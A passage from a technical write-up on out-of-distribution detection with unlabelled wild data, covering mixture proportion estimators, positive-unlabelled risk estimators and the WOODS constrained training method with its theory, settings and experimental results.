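| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.20 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) | 0.88 and 0.92 | 0.12 |

In the second row, $P_{\text{out}}$ is 40% $P_{\text{in}}$ and 60% another distribution, (0, 1/6, 5/6). The estimate includes only the 60%, so it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 instead of 0.2. More data would not correct this error, which also makes a detector look better than it is. A detector that rejects only bin 3 accepts half of the novel inputs, but with $\pi = 0.12$ the equation at the start of this section gives 17%.

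In the first row, bin 1 is an anchor set, a region where familiar inputs occur and novel ones never do. The anchor-set condition, which is stronger than irreducibility, requires such a region to have at least some fixed probability under $P_{\text{in}}$. Suppose each input is a single number, and familiar and novel inputs both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2. Every interval contains some of both kinds, so there is no anchor set. But the ratio of novel to familiar inputs approaches zero far to the left, so $P_{\text{out}}$ is irreducible. An estimator has to detect this from a thin tail, since only 2.3% of familiar inputs and about 0.003% of novel ones lie below −2.

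Irreducibility fails if the novel inputs instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Their density is then at least half the familiar density everywhere, so at $\pi = 0.2$ the estimate would be 0.1. For photographs, an anchor set seems plausible as long as some pictures of cats could not be mistaken for anything else. It is less plausible if the novel images include poor shots of familiar objects.

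### The smallest-ratio estimator

Nobody can check every possible set of inputs, so Blanchard and colleagues use the regions that detectors from a chosen set accept. For any detector, $\pi \ge 1 - a_{\text{wild}}/a_{\text{in}}$. To allow for sampling error, they add a margin to the measured $a_{\text{wild}}$ and subtract one from the measured $a_{\text{in}}$:

$$\hat\pi = 1 - \inf_h \frac{\hat a_{\text{wild}}(h) + \eta_m}{\hat a_{\text{in}}(h) - \eta_n}.$$

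The margins $\eta_m$ and $\eta_n$, for $m$ wild and $n$ ID inputs, must hold for every detector $h$ in the set at once. If each margin does so with probability $1-\delta$, the true $\pi$ is at least $\hat\pi$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This lower bound holds even when $P_{\text{out}}$ is not irreducible.

A detector that accepts only the most typical familiar inputs tends to give the lowest true ratio, but the ratio's small denominator magnifies the effect of the margins. For a set of detectors with VC dimension 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula that Blanchard and colleagues use gives a margin of about 0.29 with 10,000 inputs in each sample. If the best detector accepts half of the familiar inputs and no novel ones, the adjusted ratio at $\pi = 0.2$ is then above 3, so the lower bound on $\pi$ is negative and therefore useless. With a million inputs in each sample, the margin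 is about 0.036 and the lower bound is 0.06.

If the set of detectors grows with the samples until it can approximate any detector, $\hat\pi$ converges to the smallest novel share for every pair of distributions. However, Blanchard and colleagues also show that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, because for every estimator and sample size, some pair of distributions gives an average error above a fixed constant. They further prove that no method can give a useful upper limit on $\pi$ that holds for all distributions on continuous inputs, because novel inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from familiar ones. Under the contamination model, a lower bound above zero is therefore evidence that a log contains novel inputs, but a log is never enough to rule them out.

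A guaranteed rate therefore requires a stronger assumption than irreducibility. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved a rate under an additional condition on the distributions. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the rate as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. They trace the anchor-set condition to Scott and to Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), who presented what they believed was the first efficient algorithm with a proven rate in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embeddings of Distributions*. The algorithm compares distributions using averages of many features of the inputs. Garg and colleagues found that it does poorly on high-dimensional data such as images.

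### Best bin estimation

The method that Garg and colleagues proposed, best bin estimation, uses a neural network to reduce each input to one number. The user splits both the labelled and the wild data into a training part and a held-out part, and trains a network on the first part to tell labelled inputs from wild ones. Its output on the held-out inputs, higher for those that look more like labelled data, is the score. For a threshold $c$, let $a_{\text{in}}(c)$, $a_{\text{out}}(c)$ and $a_{\text{wild}}(c)$ be the shares of each kind that score at least $c$. Then

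$$\frac{a_{\text{wild}}(c)}{a_{\text{in}}(c)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{a_{\text{out}}(c)}{a_{\text{in}}(c)}.$$

If the inputs scoring above some threshold (the "top bin") include familiar inputs but no novel ones, the last term is zero and the ratio is exactly $1-\pi$. Suppose the held-out data contain 10,000 labelled and 10,000 wild inputs, of which 3,000 labelled and 2,700 wild inputs score above the threshold. The ratio is 0.9, so the estimate of $\pi$ is 0.1. If 30 novel inputs also score above the threshold, the ratio rises to 0.91 and the estimate falls to 0.09. Sampling error matters more here, adding a margin of about four percentage points on either side of the estimate.

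To choose the threshold, the method minimises the measured ratio plus a penalty, which, apart from a factor close to 1, is

$$\frac{1}{\hat a_{\text{in}}(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

With 10,000 held-out inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.09 for a bin with 30% of the labelled inputs and 2.7 for a bin with 1%. The larger penalty on small bins prevents the method from choosing a tiny bin whose ratio is low by chance. The final estimate uses the ratio without the penalty.

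Garg and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$ if a pure top bin exists. The bound does not depend on the network's complexity, because the network is fixed before the held-out data are used to choose the threshold. The network also does not have to rank all inputs correctly. In a small example with two triangular clouds of points, a linear classifier learned a tilted boundary and ranked many points wrongly, but its top bin was still pure. If no pure top bin exists, the method underestimates $\pi$.

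The weak point is training. As a large network memorises which images came from the wild log, its top bin becomes less pure. Garg and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating and training:

1. Train the network to separate labelled from wild inputs for a warm-up period, 100 epochs in their main experiments.
2. Estimate $\pi$ on the held-out data with best bin estimation.
3. Set aside the share $1-\hat\pi$ of the wild training inputs that the network scores as most familiar.
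4. Train for one epoch to separate the labelled inputs from the remaining wild ones, then go back to step 2 and start again from the full wild training set.

When $\pi = 0.1$, step 3 should remove 90% of the wild inputs. With a perfect ranking, estimating $\pi$ as 0.05 would also remove half of the novel inputs, while estimating it as 0.15 would leave a set that is one-third familiar. The warm-up matters because early estimates of the familiar share are often close to 1, and using them would remove nearly all the inputs.

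The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated share, in percentage points, when half of the unlabelled data was novel. The kernel method is by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

| Familiar and novel classes | Network | Best bin estimation alone | With alternating training | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes and the other five | ResNet-18 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| The same | Fully connected | 17.7 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
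| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ResNet-18 | 17.6 | 7.8 | 33.1 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 | Fully connected | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Film reviews, positive and negative | BERT | 1.1 | 0.8 | not reported |

Alternating training helped in four of these five cases. The exception is the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, probably because it is poor at recognising photographs. The comparison favoured the baseline, best bin estimation alone, because the experimenters used true labels to choose when to stop its training, which a real user cannot do.

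But half is a far larger novel share than the 10% usual in OOD experiments. When Garg and colleagues varied the share, they left out the cases with few novel inputs for CIFAR-10 and the film reviews because every method gave trivial results there. Even if the error stayed at 2.6 points at $\pi = 0.1$, it would be about a quarter of the share being estimated. On photographs, then, the evidence for these estimators is weakest when the novel share is small, which is when users of wild data are most likely to need them.

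### Recent estimators

Best bin estimation is still used, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), though that paper's summary of the method minimises the ratio without the penalty. Implementations should keep the penalty, because Garg and colleagues got poor estimates when they minimised the raw ratio with a related estimator by Scott.

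The novel share may change from one month's log to the next. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate the share in a new unlabelled sample using that sample, labelled examples of one class and an older mixture. Their kernel method has an explicit formula and a computable error bound, and it matched or beat competing methods on synthetic and real data.

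If the labelled set also contains novel inputs, the learner has two mixtures and no clean sample. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, showed that the data determine the novel share of each mixture if the two contamination rates add up to less than 1 and neither pure distribution contains a portion of the other. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) uses the same setting. Once the shares are known, subtraction recovers the pure distributions. For instance, if the novel shares are 5% and 20%, $P_{\text{in}}$ is 4/3 of the cleaner mixture minus 1/3 of the other.

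When there are several familiar classes, *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) estimates a separate share for each, starting with a detector that separates that class from the mixture. The method does not assume fixed class proportions, so it could help when cats are more common in the log than in the training set. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) covers cases where irreducibility fails. It multiplies an estimate from a modified mixture by a correction factor, and converges almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The correction requires outside knowledge because, as the three-bin example shows, the two samples alone cannot supply it.

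### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Most of these estimators come from learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning, the study of how to train a two-class classifier when only one class has labelled examples. In medical records, for example, a recorded diagnosis marks a positive case, but a patient without one may still have the disease. For OOD detection, the positives are the labelled ID inputs with all their classes merged, the unlabelled examples are the wild data, and the negatives are the OOD inputs.

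Let $\ell_+(x)$ be the detector's loss on $x$ if the right answer is "familiar", and $\ell_-(x)$ its loss if the right answer is "novel". The average loss on the wild data, or risk, is

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_+] + \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell_-].$$

The learner has no OOD sample for the last term, but the contamination model gives $\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell_-] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}[\ell_-] - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_-]$. Therefore

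$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_+] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}[\ell_-] - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_-].$$

Replacing each expectation with a sample average gives the unbiased risk estimator. It treats every wild input as novel, then subtracts the estimated contribution of the familiar ones. For a fixed detector and the true value of $\pi$, its average over samples equals the true risk.

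Training a large network on it is another matter. Count each error as a loss of 1, let $\pi = 0.1$, and take a network that has memorised its data, so that it accepts every labelled image and rejects every wild one. The estimated risk is 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, although a true risk cannot be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by not letting the estimated novel part fall below zero:

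$$\tilde R = (1-\pi)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{in}}[\ell_+] + \max\!\Big\{0,\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{wild}}[\ell_-] - (1-\pi)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{in}}[\ell_-]\Big\}.$$

When the second part becomes negative on a small batch of training data, their algorithm takes a step that raises it. The estimator is now biased, but for a fixed detector with some remaining loss on novel inputs, the bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow. In one experiment, Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd digits using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the unbiased estimator, the test loss rose late in training while the training loss fell below zero. The non-negative version prevented this. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on the non-negative version, with a different loss for classes of very unequal size.

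Even so, setting aside the most familiar-looking wild inputs worked better in the tests by Garg and colleagues. On the two halves of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the non-negative estimator reached 77.2% accuracy when given the true share, while the alternating procedure reached 82.7% without it. A network trained with true labels for the negative examples reached 86.9%.

Both risk estimators need a value for $\pi$. If the user supplies $\pi'$ instead, the estimated novel part becomes, on average and before any cut-off at zero,

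$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ell_-] + (\pi'-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ell_-].$$

If $\pi'$ is too high, the second term penalises the detector for accepting familiar inputs. With the unbiased estimator and a loss of 1 per error, setting $\pi'$ to 0.2 when the true proportion is 0.1 lowers the net weight on each wrongly rejected familiar input from 0.9 to 0.7. The detector then rejects too readily. With unlimited data, however, the best ranking of inputs stays the same, and the user can reset the threshold with held-out ID inputs.

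If $\pi'$ is too low, the non-negative estimator loses information that no choice of threshold can restore. For example, if the true novel fraction is 0.1 but the user assumes 0.05, a detector that accepts every familiar input and half of the novel ones accepts 95% of the wild data, so the estimated novel part is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. A perfect detector accepts 90%, which gives 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, and the estimator sets this to zero too. Rejecting the other half of the novel inputs therefore does not lower the loss.

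Yet in experiments by Kiryo and colleagues, assuming too small a novel share did less harm than assuming too large a share. They multiplied the true familiar share by factors from 0.8 to 1.2. The true value worked best on handwritten digits, but a slightly low novel share gave the lowest test loss on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, assuming 52% worked better than the true 60%. They attribute this to the cut-off at zero, which takes effect sooner when the assumed novel share is lower and so limits overfitting. The calculation above ignores overfitting, so the two results are compatible.

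These experiments had novel shares of 50% to 60%. When novel inputs are rarer, the same relative error in the familiar share causes a larger relative error in the novel share. At $\pi = 0.1$, underestimating the familiar share by 10% puts the assumed novel share at 19%, almost twice the true value. Overestimating it by 10% puts the novel share at 1%, and overestimating it by 20% is impossible because the familiar share would exceed 100%.

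## Training on the whole mixture under constraints

The risk estimators of PU learning need a value for $\pi$, but users don't need one if they fix the share of familiar inputs that the detector may reject. WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision), by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, takes this approach. It trains one network to accept as few wild inputs as possible while rejecting at most a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs and keeping the classification loss on ID inputs at or below $\tau$.

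A detector that already rejects the share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs can reject more wild inputs only by catching more novel ones, as in the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues. WOODS adds the limit $\tau$ because its detector and classifier share a network. Without this limit, the network could get better at separating wild images from labelled ones by getting worse at telling cats from dogs.

### From counts to a trainable loss

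A network cannot learn from a count of accepted inputs, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the count the same. WOODS therefore replaces the count with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Let $g(x)$ be the detector's output, positive when it rejects $x$ and negative when it accepts $x$. Each input then has two losses:

- The accept loss, $\sigma(-g(x))$, is near 1 when the detector firmly accepts $x$.
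- The reject loss, $\sigma(g(x))$, is near 1 when the detector firmly rejects $x$.

They add up to 1 for every input, because $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$. With $m$ wild inputs $\tilde x_i$ and $n$ labelled inputs $(x_j, y_j)$, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(-g_\theta(\tilde x_i)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(g_\theta(x_j)) \le \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p_{y_j}(x_j) \le \tau,$$

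where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The wild data get the accept loss and the labelled data get the reject loss.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues write the accept loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(g(x), \text{in})$ and the reject loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(g(x), \text{out})$. The second argument is the decision that the loss counts as an error, whereas loss functions usually take the correct label in that position. Anyone who reads "in" as the correct label will train the detector backwards.

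WOODS sets $g(x) = w\,E(x)$, the energy times a learned slope $w$. With $w > 0$, the detector accepts inputs with negative energy and rejects those with positive energy. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) gives the reject loss in this form, as $1/(1+e^{-wE(x)})$. The formula in the WOODS paper has the opposite sign in the exponent, so it works as described only if $w$ is negative. Since training can change the sign of $w$, implementers should check it.

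The two tasks can share a set of logits without much conflict when detection uses the energy, because shifting all the logits equally changes the energy but not the class probabilities. With ten equal logits, the energy is positive when each logit is below −2.30. An ordinary classifier usually produces energies well below zero. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 photograph had an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11, so a threshold at zero would accept both.

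The slope $w$ affects how easily training can separate the house number from the photograph. At $w = 1$, the house number's accept loss is 0.999, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the network learns very little from it. At $w = 0.1$, the loss is 0.67 and its gradient with respect to the energy is about 27 times larger, but the photograph's reject loss is now 0.25, well over a limit of 0.05.

The smooth version also changes what $\alpha$ means. If $wE(x)$ were −2.94 for every familiar image, the average reject loss would be 0.05 even though the detector accepted them all. At the same average, the detector could reject up to 10% of familiar images, because each rejected image has a loss of at least 0.5. The user therefore still has to set the final threshold on held-out familiar images.

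### The augmented Lagrangian

A simple way to enforce a limit is to add the limited quantity to the loss with some weight $\kappa$. To see what weight the ID limit needs, let $R_{\text{out}}$ be the average accept loss on novel inputs and $R_{\text{in}}$ the average reject loss on familiar ones. Because the two losses add up to 1, the average accept loss on wild data is

$$R_{\text{wild}} = \pi R_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)(1-R_{\text{in}}).$$

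Adding $\kappa R_{\text{in}}$ gives

$$\pi R_{\text{out}} + \big(\kappa - (1-\pi)\big)R_{\text{in}} + (1-\pi).$$

If $\kappa$ is below $1-\pi$, the total falls when the network rejects familiar inputs. At $\pi = 0.1$, $\kappa$ must therefore exceed 0.9, by a margin that depends on how hard the novel inputs are to separate. With this loss, the unbiased estimator from PU learning is equivalent to the total with $\kappa = 2(1-\pi)$, apart from a constant. WOODS instead adjusts $\kappa$ during training until the network meets the limit $\alpha$.

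It does this with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Let $u$ be the amount by which a constraint exceeds its limit, such as $R_{\text{in}} - \alpha$. The method adds

$$\psi_\beta(u,\lambda) = \begin{cases}\lambda u + \dfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \lambda + \beta u \ge 0,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\lambda^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ is called the multiplier and $\beta > 0$ the penalty parameter. The slope of this function in $u$ is $\max(0, \lambda + \beta u)$, which serves as the weight $\kappa$. The part $\beta u$ responds immediately to a violation, while $\lambda$ builds up from past ones. When the constraint holds by a wide margin, the weight drops to zero.

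A penalty without a multiplier would leave the reject loss above its limit. At $\pi = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the weight reaches the required 0.9 only if $\beta u = 0.9$, so even $\beta = 18$ leaves an excess of $u = 0.05$. A very large $\beta$ would shrink this excess but make the loss so steep in some directions that training becomes difficult. Once $\lambda$ has risen to the required weight, $u$ can fall to zero with a moderate $\beta$.

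WOODS has one multiplier and one penalty parameter for each constraint. Training goes as follows:

1. Start from a network that can already classify the ID images.
2. At each step, draw equal batches of labelled and wild images. Compute the average accept loss on the wild ones, add the two penalty terms for the labelled ones, and take a gradient step on the network's weights.
3. After each epoch, compute the average reject loss and classification loss over the whole labelled set, and from these the violation $u$ of each constraint. If $\lambda + \beta u \ge 0$, add $\mu u$ to that constraint's $\lambda$, where $\mu$ is a step size. Otherwise, subtract $\mu\lambda/\beta$.
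4. Multiply a constraint's $\beta$ by a factor $\gamma > 1$ if its loss is above the limit by more than a set tolerance. Then begin the next epoch.

Step 2 applies the penalty to small batches, so it only approximates the original method, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge. Since $\psi$ is convex in $u$, on average a loss that fluctuates from batch to batch incurs at least as large a penalty as a steady loss with the same mean. The batch version is therefore slightly stricter than the original.

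The table lists the published settings beside the defaults from the software library pytorch-ood. The defaults come from *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.scone*, which applies the same augmented Lagrangian to SCONE, Bai and colleagues' extension of WOODS.

| Setting | Katz-Samuels and colleagues | pytorch-ood default |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on ID reject loss, $\alpha$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit on classification loss, $\tau$ | twice the starting classifier's loss | the same |
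| Step size for the multipliers, $\mu$ | 0.1, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Growth factor for $\beta$, $\gamma$ | 1.1 or 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tolerance before $\beta$ grows | 0.05 | 0 |

The library starts each $\lambda$ at 0 and each $\beta$ at 1. Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained the network's weights with a learning rate of 0.001, halving it after 50%, 75% and 90% of the epochs. They chose among settings using validation images known to be OOD, which a user with only a log of wild data would not have.

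### What the theory guarantees

Katz-Samuels and colleagues support the training problem with a theorem, their Proposition 3.1. Let $\hat\theta$ be the network that solves the problem on the samples, with a small allowance on both limits. Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest value of $R_{\text{out}}$ that any network in the set achieves within the original limits on the true distributions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

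$$R_{\text{out}}(\hat\theta) \le \text{opt} + \frac{c_1}{\pi}(\varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_m), \qquad R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta) \le \alpha + c_2\,\varepsilon_n,$$

and the classification loss is at most $\tau + c_3\,\varepsilon_n$. The $c$'s are constants, and for a sample of size $k$,

$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6/\delta)}{k}} + 2C_k,$$

where $C_k$ is the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks. In words, the solution is nearly as good at catching novel inputs as the best permitted network and nearly meets both limits, with a gap that shrinks as the samples grow and widens as $\pi$ falls.

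The proof depends on the identity $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$. Without it, the contamination model gives only

$$R_{\text{wild}} = \pi R_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\sigma(-g)],$$

and the last term is an accept loss on familiar inputs, which the constraint does not mention. The identity turns it into $1 - R_{\text{in}}$, which the constraint does control. Now take the best permitted network, marked with a star, and assume that it uses up its whole allowance, so that $R_{\text{in}}^* = \alpha$. Subtracting its equation from that of any other network gives

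$$R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{out}}^* = \frac{(R_{\text{wild}} - R_{\text{wild}}^*) + (1-\pi)(R_{\text{in}} - \alpha)}{\pi}.$$

Both brackets in the numerator depend on distributions that the learner has samples from, so standard results bound how far they can be from their sample values. Blanchard and colleagues gave the same expression for error counts, and the identity extends it to a loss that can be used to train a network.

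The theorem does not fully cover WOODS as people run it. It is limited to two familiar classes, but this matters little because the part about detection doesn't use the number of classes. Its treatment of the classification loss has a gap, because the argument needs a bounded loss and $-\log p$ has no upper limit as $p$ approaches zero.

A more serious problem is that $\hat\theta$ must be a global solution of the training problem. Neither the sigmoid loss nor a deep network is convex, so gradient descent may stop at a much worse solution. The proof also assumes that some network achieves the best $R_{\text{out}}$ with a reject loss of exactly $\alpha$ while satisfying the classification constraint. Katz-Samuels and colleagues give an example where this holds, but it uses separate weights for the detector and the classifier. WOODS computes both from the same logits, so the example does not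 show that the assumption holds there.

As they concede, $C_k$ also gives no useful limit for deep networks. Even if it were zero and $c_1$ were 1, with 25,000 labelled and 25,000 wild images, $\pi = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem would still allow a gap of 0.39 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. The theorem is a good reason to minimise this loss under these constraints, but it gives almost no information about the error rate of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR.

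### WOODS-alt and the hinge loss

The theorem does not cover WOODS-alt, the version with the lowest FPR95. WOODS-alt replaces the energy with the single output $g(x)$ of a small network, which has 300 hidden units and is attached to the classifier's last hidden layer. It also replaces the sigmoid with the hinge loss, so the accept loss is $\max(0, 1-g)$ and the reject loss is $\max(0, 1+g)$.

These two losses do not add up to a constant. Suppose one detector gives every familiar image $g = -1$ and another gives every one $g = -3$. Both have a reject loss of 0 on familiar images, but their accept losses are 2 and 4. At $\pi = 0.1$, the second detector's wild loss on familiar images is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 higher, though both detectors accept all of them. The first detector would therefore have the lower total wild loss even if its loss on novel images were 17 higher than the second's. Minimising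 the wild loss can thus favour the detector that is worse at the actual task.

Using a different convex loss would not fix the proof. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) cites the result that a non-negative loss with this kind of symmetry cannot be convex. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), the only convex loss with this symmetry is the "unhinged" loss, which has no lower bound.

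The hinge does have the advantage of limiting rejections more tightly. It is at least 1 for every rejected image, so if the reject loss averages 5% on the labelled images, the detector rejects at most 5% of them. With the sigmoid, the same average loss means that it rejects at most 10%.

### Results when the novel inputs stay the same

The table gives FPR95 in the stationary setting at $\pi = 0.1$, along with classification accuracy. The Mahalanobis score had the best CIFAR-100 average among the ID-only methods that Katz-Samuels and colleagues compared. It measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the familiar classes.

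| Method | CIFAR-100, average | Textures only | Places365 only | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ID data only | 59.63% | 39.39% | 88.83% | 75.96% | 35.66% |
| Outlier exposure | 18.89% | 27.89% | 60.24% | 71.65% | 7.38% |
| Energy version of outlier exposure | 19.72% | 37.26% | 54.67% | 73.46% | 8.52% |
| WOODS | 11.53% | 17.92% | 37.90% | 74.79% | 3.77% |
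| WOODS-alt | 7.80% | 9.12% | 29.58% | 75.22% | 2.76% |

Outlier exposure on the same images achieved most of the drop from 59.63% to 11.53%. Textures and Places365 accounted for 88% of WOODS's further gain over outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. On house numbers and the two LSUN datasets, outlier exposure was already below 4%. WOODS also kept about three points more classification accuracy than outlier exposure.

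WOODS-alt beats WOODS on FPR95 but not on AUROC, which is nearly the same for both on CIFAR-100 (97.45% for WOODS and 97.43% for WOODS-alt). Its advantage is therefore specific to the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. WOODS-alt learns its detector from scratch, while WOODS starts with an energy score that already works fairly well, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS to do better on novel inputs unlike those in the wild data.

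The WOODS paper credits constrained optimisation for the gains over outlier exposure. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. WOODS differs from the energy version of outlier exposure both in how it sets the weights and in the shape of its loss. WOODS was also tuned over more settings, with six combinations of $\gamma$ and $\mu$ compared with three weights for each of the older methods. A run with the sigmoid loss and a well-chosen fixed weight would show how much the adjustable weight contributes.

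### How the novel share changes the results

Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied $\pi$, using 300K Random Images as the novel part of the wild data. The table gives FPR95 on held-out images from the same collection, with CIFAR-100 as ID data.

| Novel share $\pi$ | Outlier exposure | Energy version | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.33% | 66.91% | 62.48% |
| 0.1 | 72.18% | 64.24% | 55.51% |
| 0.2 | 65.40% | 56.07% | 49.87% |
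| 0.5 | 53.70% | 48.12% | 45.00% |
| 1 | 44.29% | 43.42% | 45.61% |

WOODS does best whenever the wild data contain familiar images. At $\pi = 1$ they contain none, and the simpler methods do as well or slightly better, though the order of the three is uncertain because WOODS has a standard error of 3 points there. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the three methods are practically tied at $\pi = 1$, between 9.82% and 10.43%. These results fit the purpose of the constraint, which is to counteract the familiar images in the wild data. A user with a clean outlier set has little reason to use the more complex method.

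WOODS's lead over outlier exposure is largest at $\pi = 0.1$, at 16.7 points, and shrinks to 12.9 at $\pi = 0.05$. WOODS therefore works better than the older methods when the novel share is low, but its performance still drops. At an FPR95 of 55.51%, the detector misses more than half of the novel images, although it trained on images of the same kind. On house numbers, which vary much less, its FPR95 was 0.52% at the same $\pi$.

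Some of the drop in performance at low $\pi$ may come from training on fewer novel images. If an epoch is one pass through the 25,000 labelled images, 50 epochs at $\pi = 0.1$ include about 125,000 draws of novel images, compared with 1.25 million at $\pi = 1$. The experiment therefore changes both the share and the number of novel images. Someone whose log is 10% novel cannot change the share but can collect a longer log and train for longer. These results do not show how much that would help.

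The factor $1/\pi$ in the theorem doubles each time $\pi$ halves. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the FPR95 of WOODS was 6.0 points higher at $\pi = 0.2$ than at $\pi = 1$, 9.8 points higher at 0.1 and 14.4 points higher at 0.05. This increase less than doubled with each halving of $\pi$, which is compatible with the theorem giving an upper bound.

### Choosing the limits and noticing when they fail

The limit $\alpha$ should be close to the share of familiar inputs that the user is willing to reject. A much lower limit forces the network to accept ambiguous inputs, and a much higher one trains the detector for a threshold that the user won't use. The tolerance needs equal care, because when $\alpha$ and the tolerance are both 0.05, an average reject loss of 0.10 does not increase $\beta$. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that WOODS met its ID constraint, they mean to within this tolerance.

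Setting $\tau$ to twice the starting loss constrains a strong classifier more tightly than a weak one. Doubling the average loss squares the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct class, so a mean of 99% may fall to 98%, but a mean of 70% may fall to 49%. A user with a weak classifier may therefore want a smaller factor. The user should also track accuracy on held-out images, because the constraint applies to training images.

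The growth factor $\gamma$ should be chosen carefully because $\beta$ never shrinks. Starting from 1, $\beta$ passes 20 after eight violations at $\gamma = 1.5$ and after 32 at $\gamma = 1.1$. With a tolerance of zero, even small fluctuations above the limit count as violations. Keeping $\mu$ no larger than $\beta$ is also sensible. A larger step can make $\lambda$ negative when the constraint holds by a wide margin, and the penalty then responds late to the next violation.

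Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, reports a case in which WOODS training became unstable. He trained it to classify diseases in photographs of apple leaves, with a wild set of 1,505 images of leaves and 1,600 of other things. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the $\beta$ for the ID constraint grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energy of familiar images rose from about −8 towards 0. He stabilised training by lowering $\mu$ to 0.001, raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 and capping $\beta$ at 5.

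Shah argues that the growing $\beta$ let the loss on wild data dominate. But this $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for rejecting familiar images, so its growth should have pushed their energy down. A more likely cause is that the penalty became so steep that each gradient step overshot. A sign error would produce the same symptoms. With the formula printed in the WOODS paper and $w = 1$, a familiar image with an energy of −8 gets a reject loss of 0.9997, so the program would raise $\beta$ after every epoch and push the energy up towards zero. An implementer can rule out a sign error before training by checking that the reject loss is lower on familiar images than on obvious outliers.

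His remedy probably also prevents the constraint from holding. About 48% of his wild set is familiar, so the weight on the ID constraint has to exceed 0.48. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, it rises to at most 0.02 over 25 epochs with $\mu = 0.001$, and $\beta u$ has to supply the rest. If the network treats familiar wild images like the labelled ones, the average reject loss with $\beta$ capped at 5 then settles at about 0.19 or higher, almost twice the limit of 0.1. The scores may still rank inputs well, but $\alpha$ no longer controls the result. A larger $\mu$ with the same cap on $\beta$ would let the multiplier reach the required weight.

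In Shah's comparison, WOODS had a lower AUROC than both outlier exposure and its energy version on all three sets of test outliers. However, the other two methods trained on outliers with no leaves mixed in, and the test outliers (cars, textures and flowers) came from different datasets. The comparison therefore does not contradict the CIFAR results, in which every method trained on the same mixture.

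## Filtering out likely novel inputs before training

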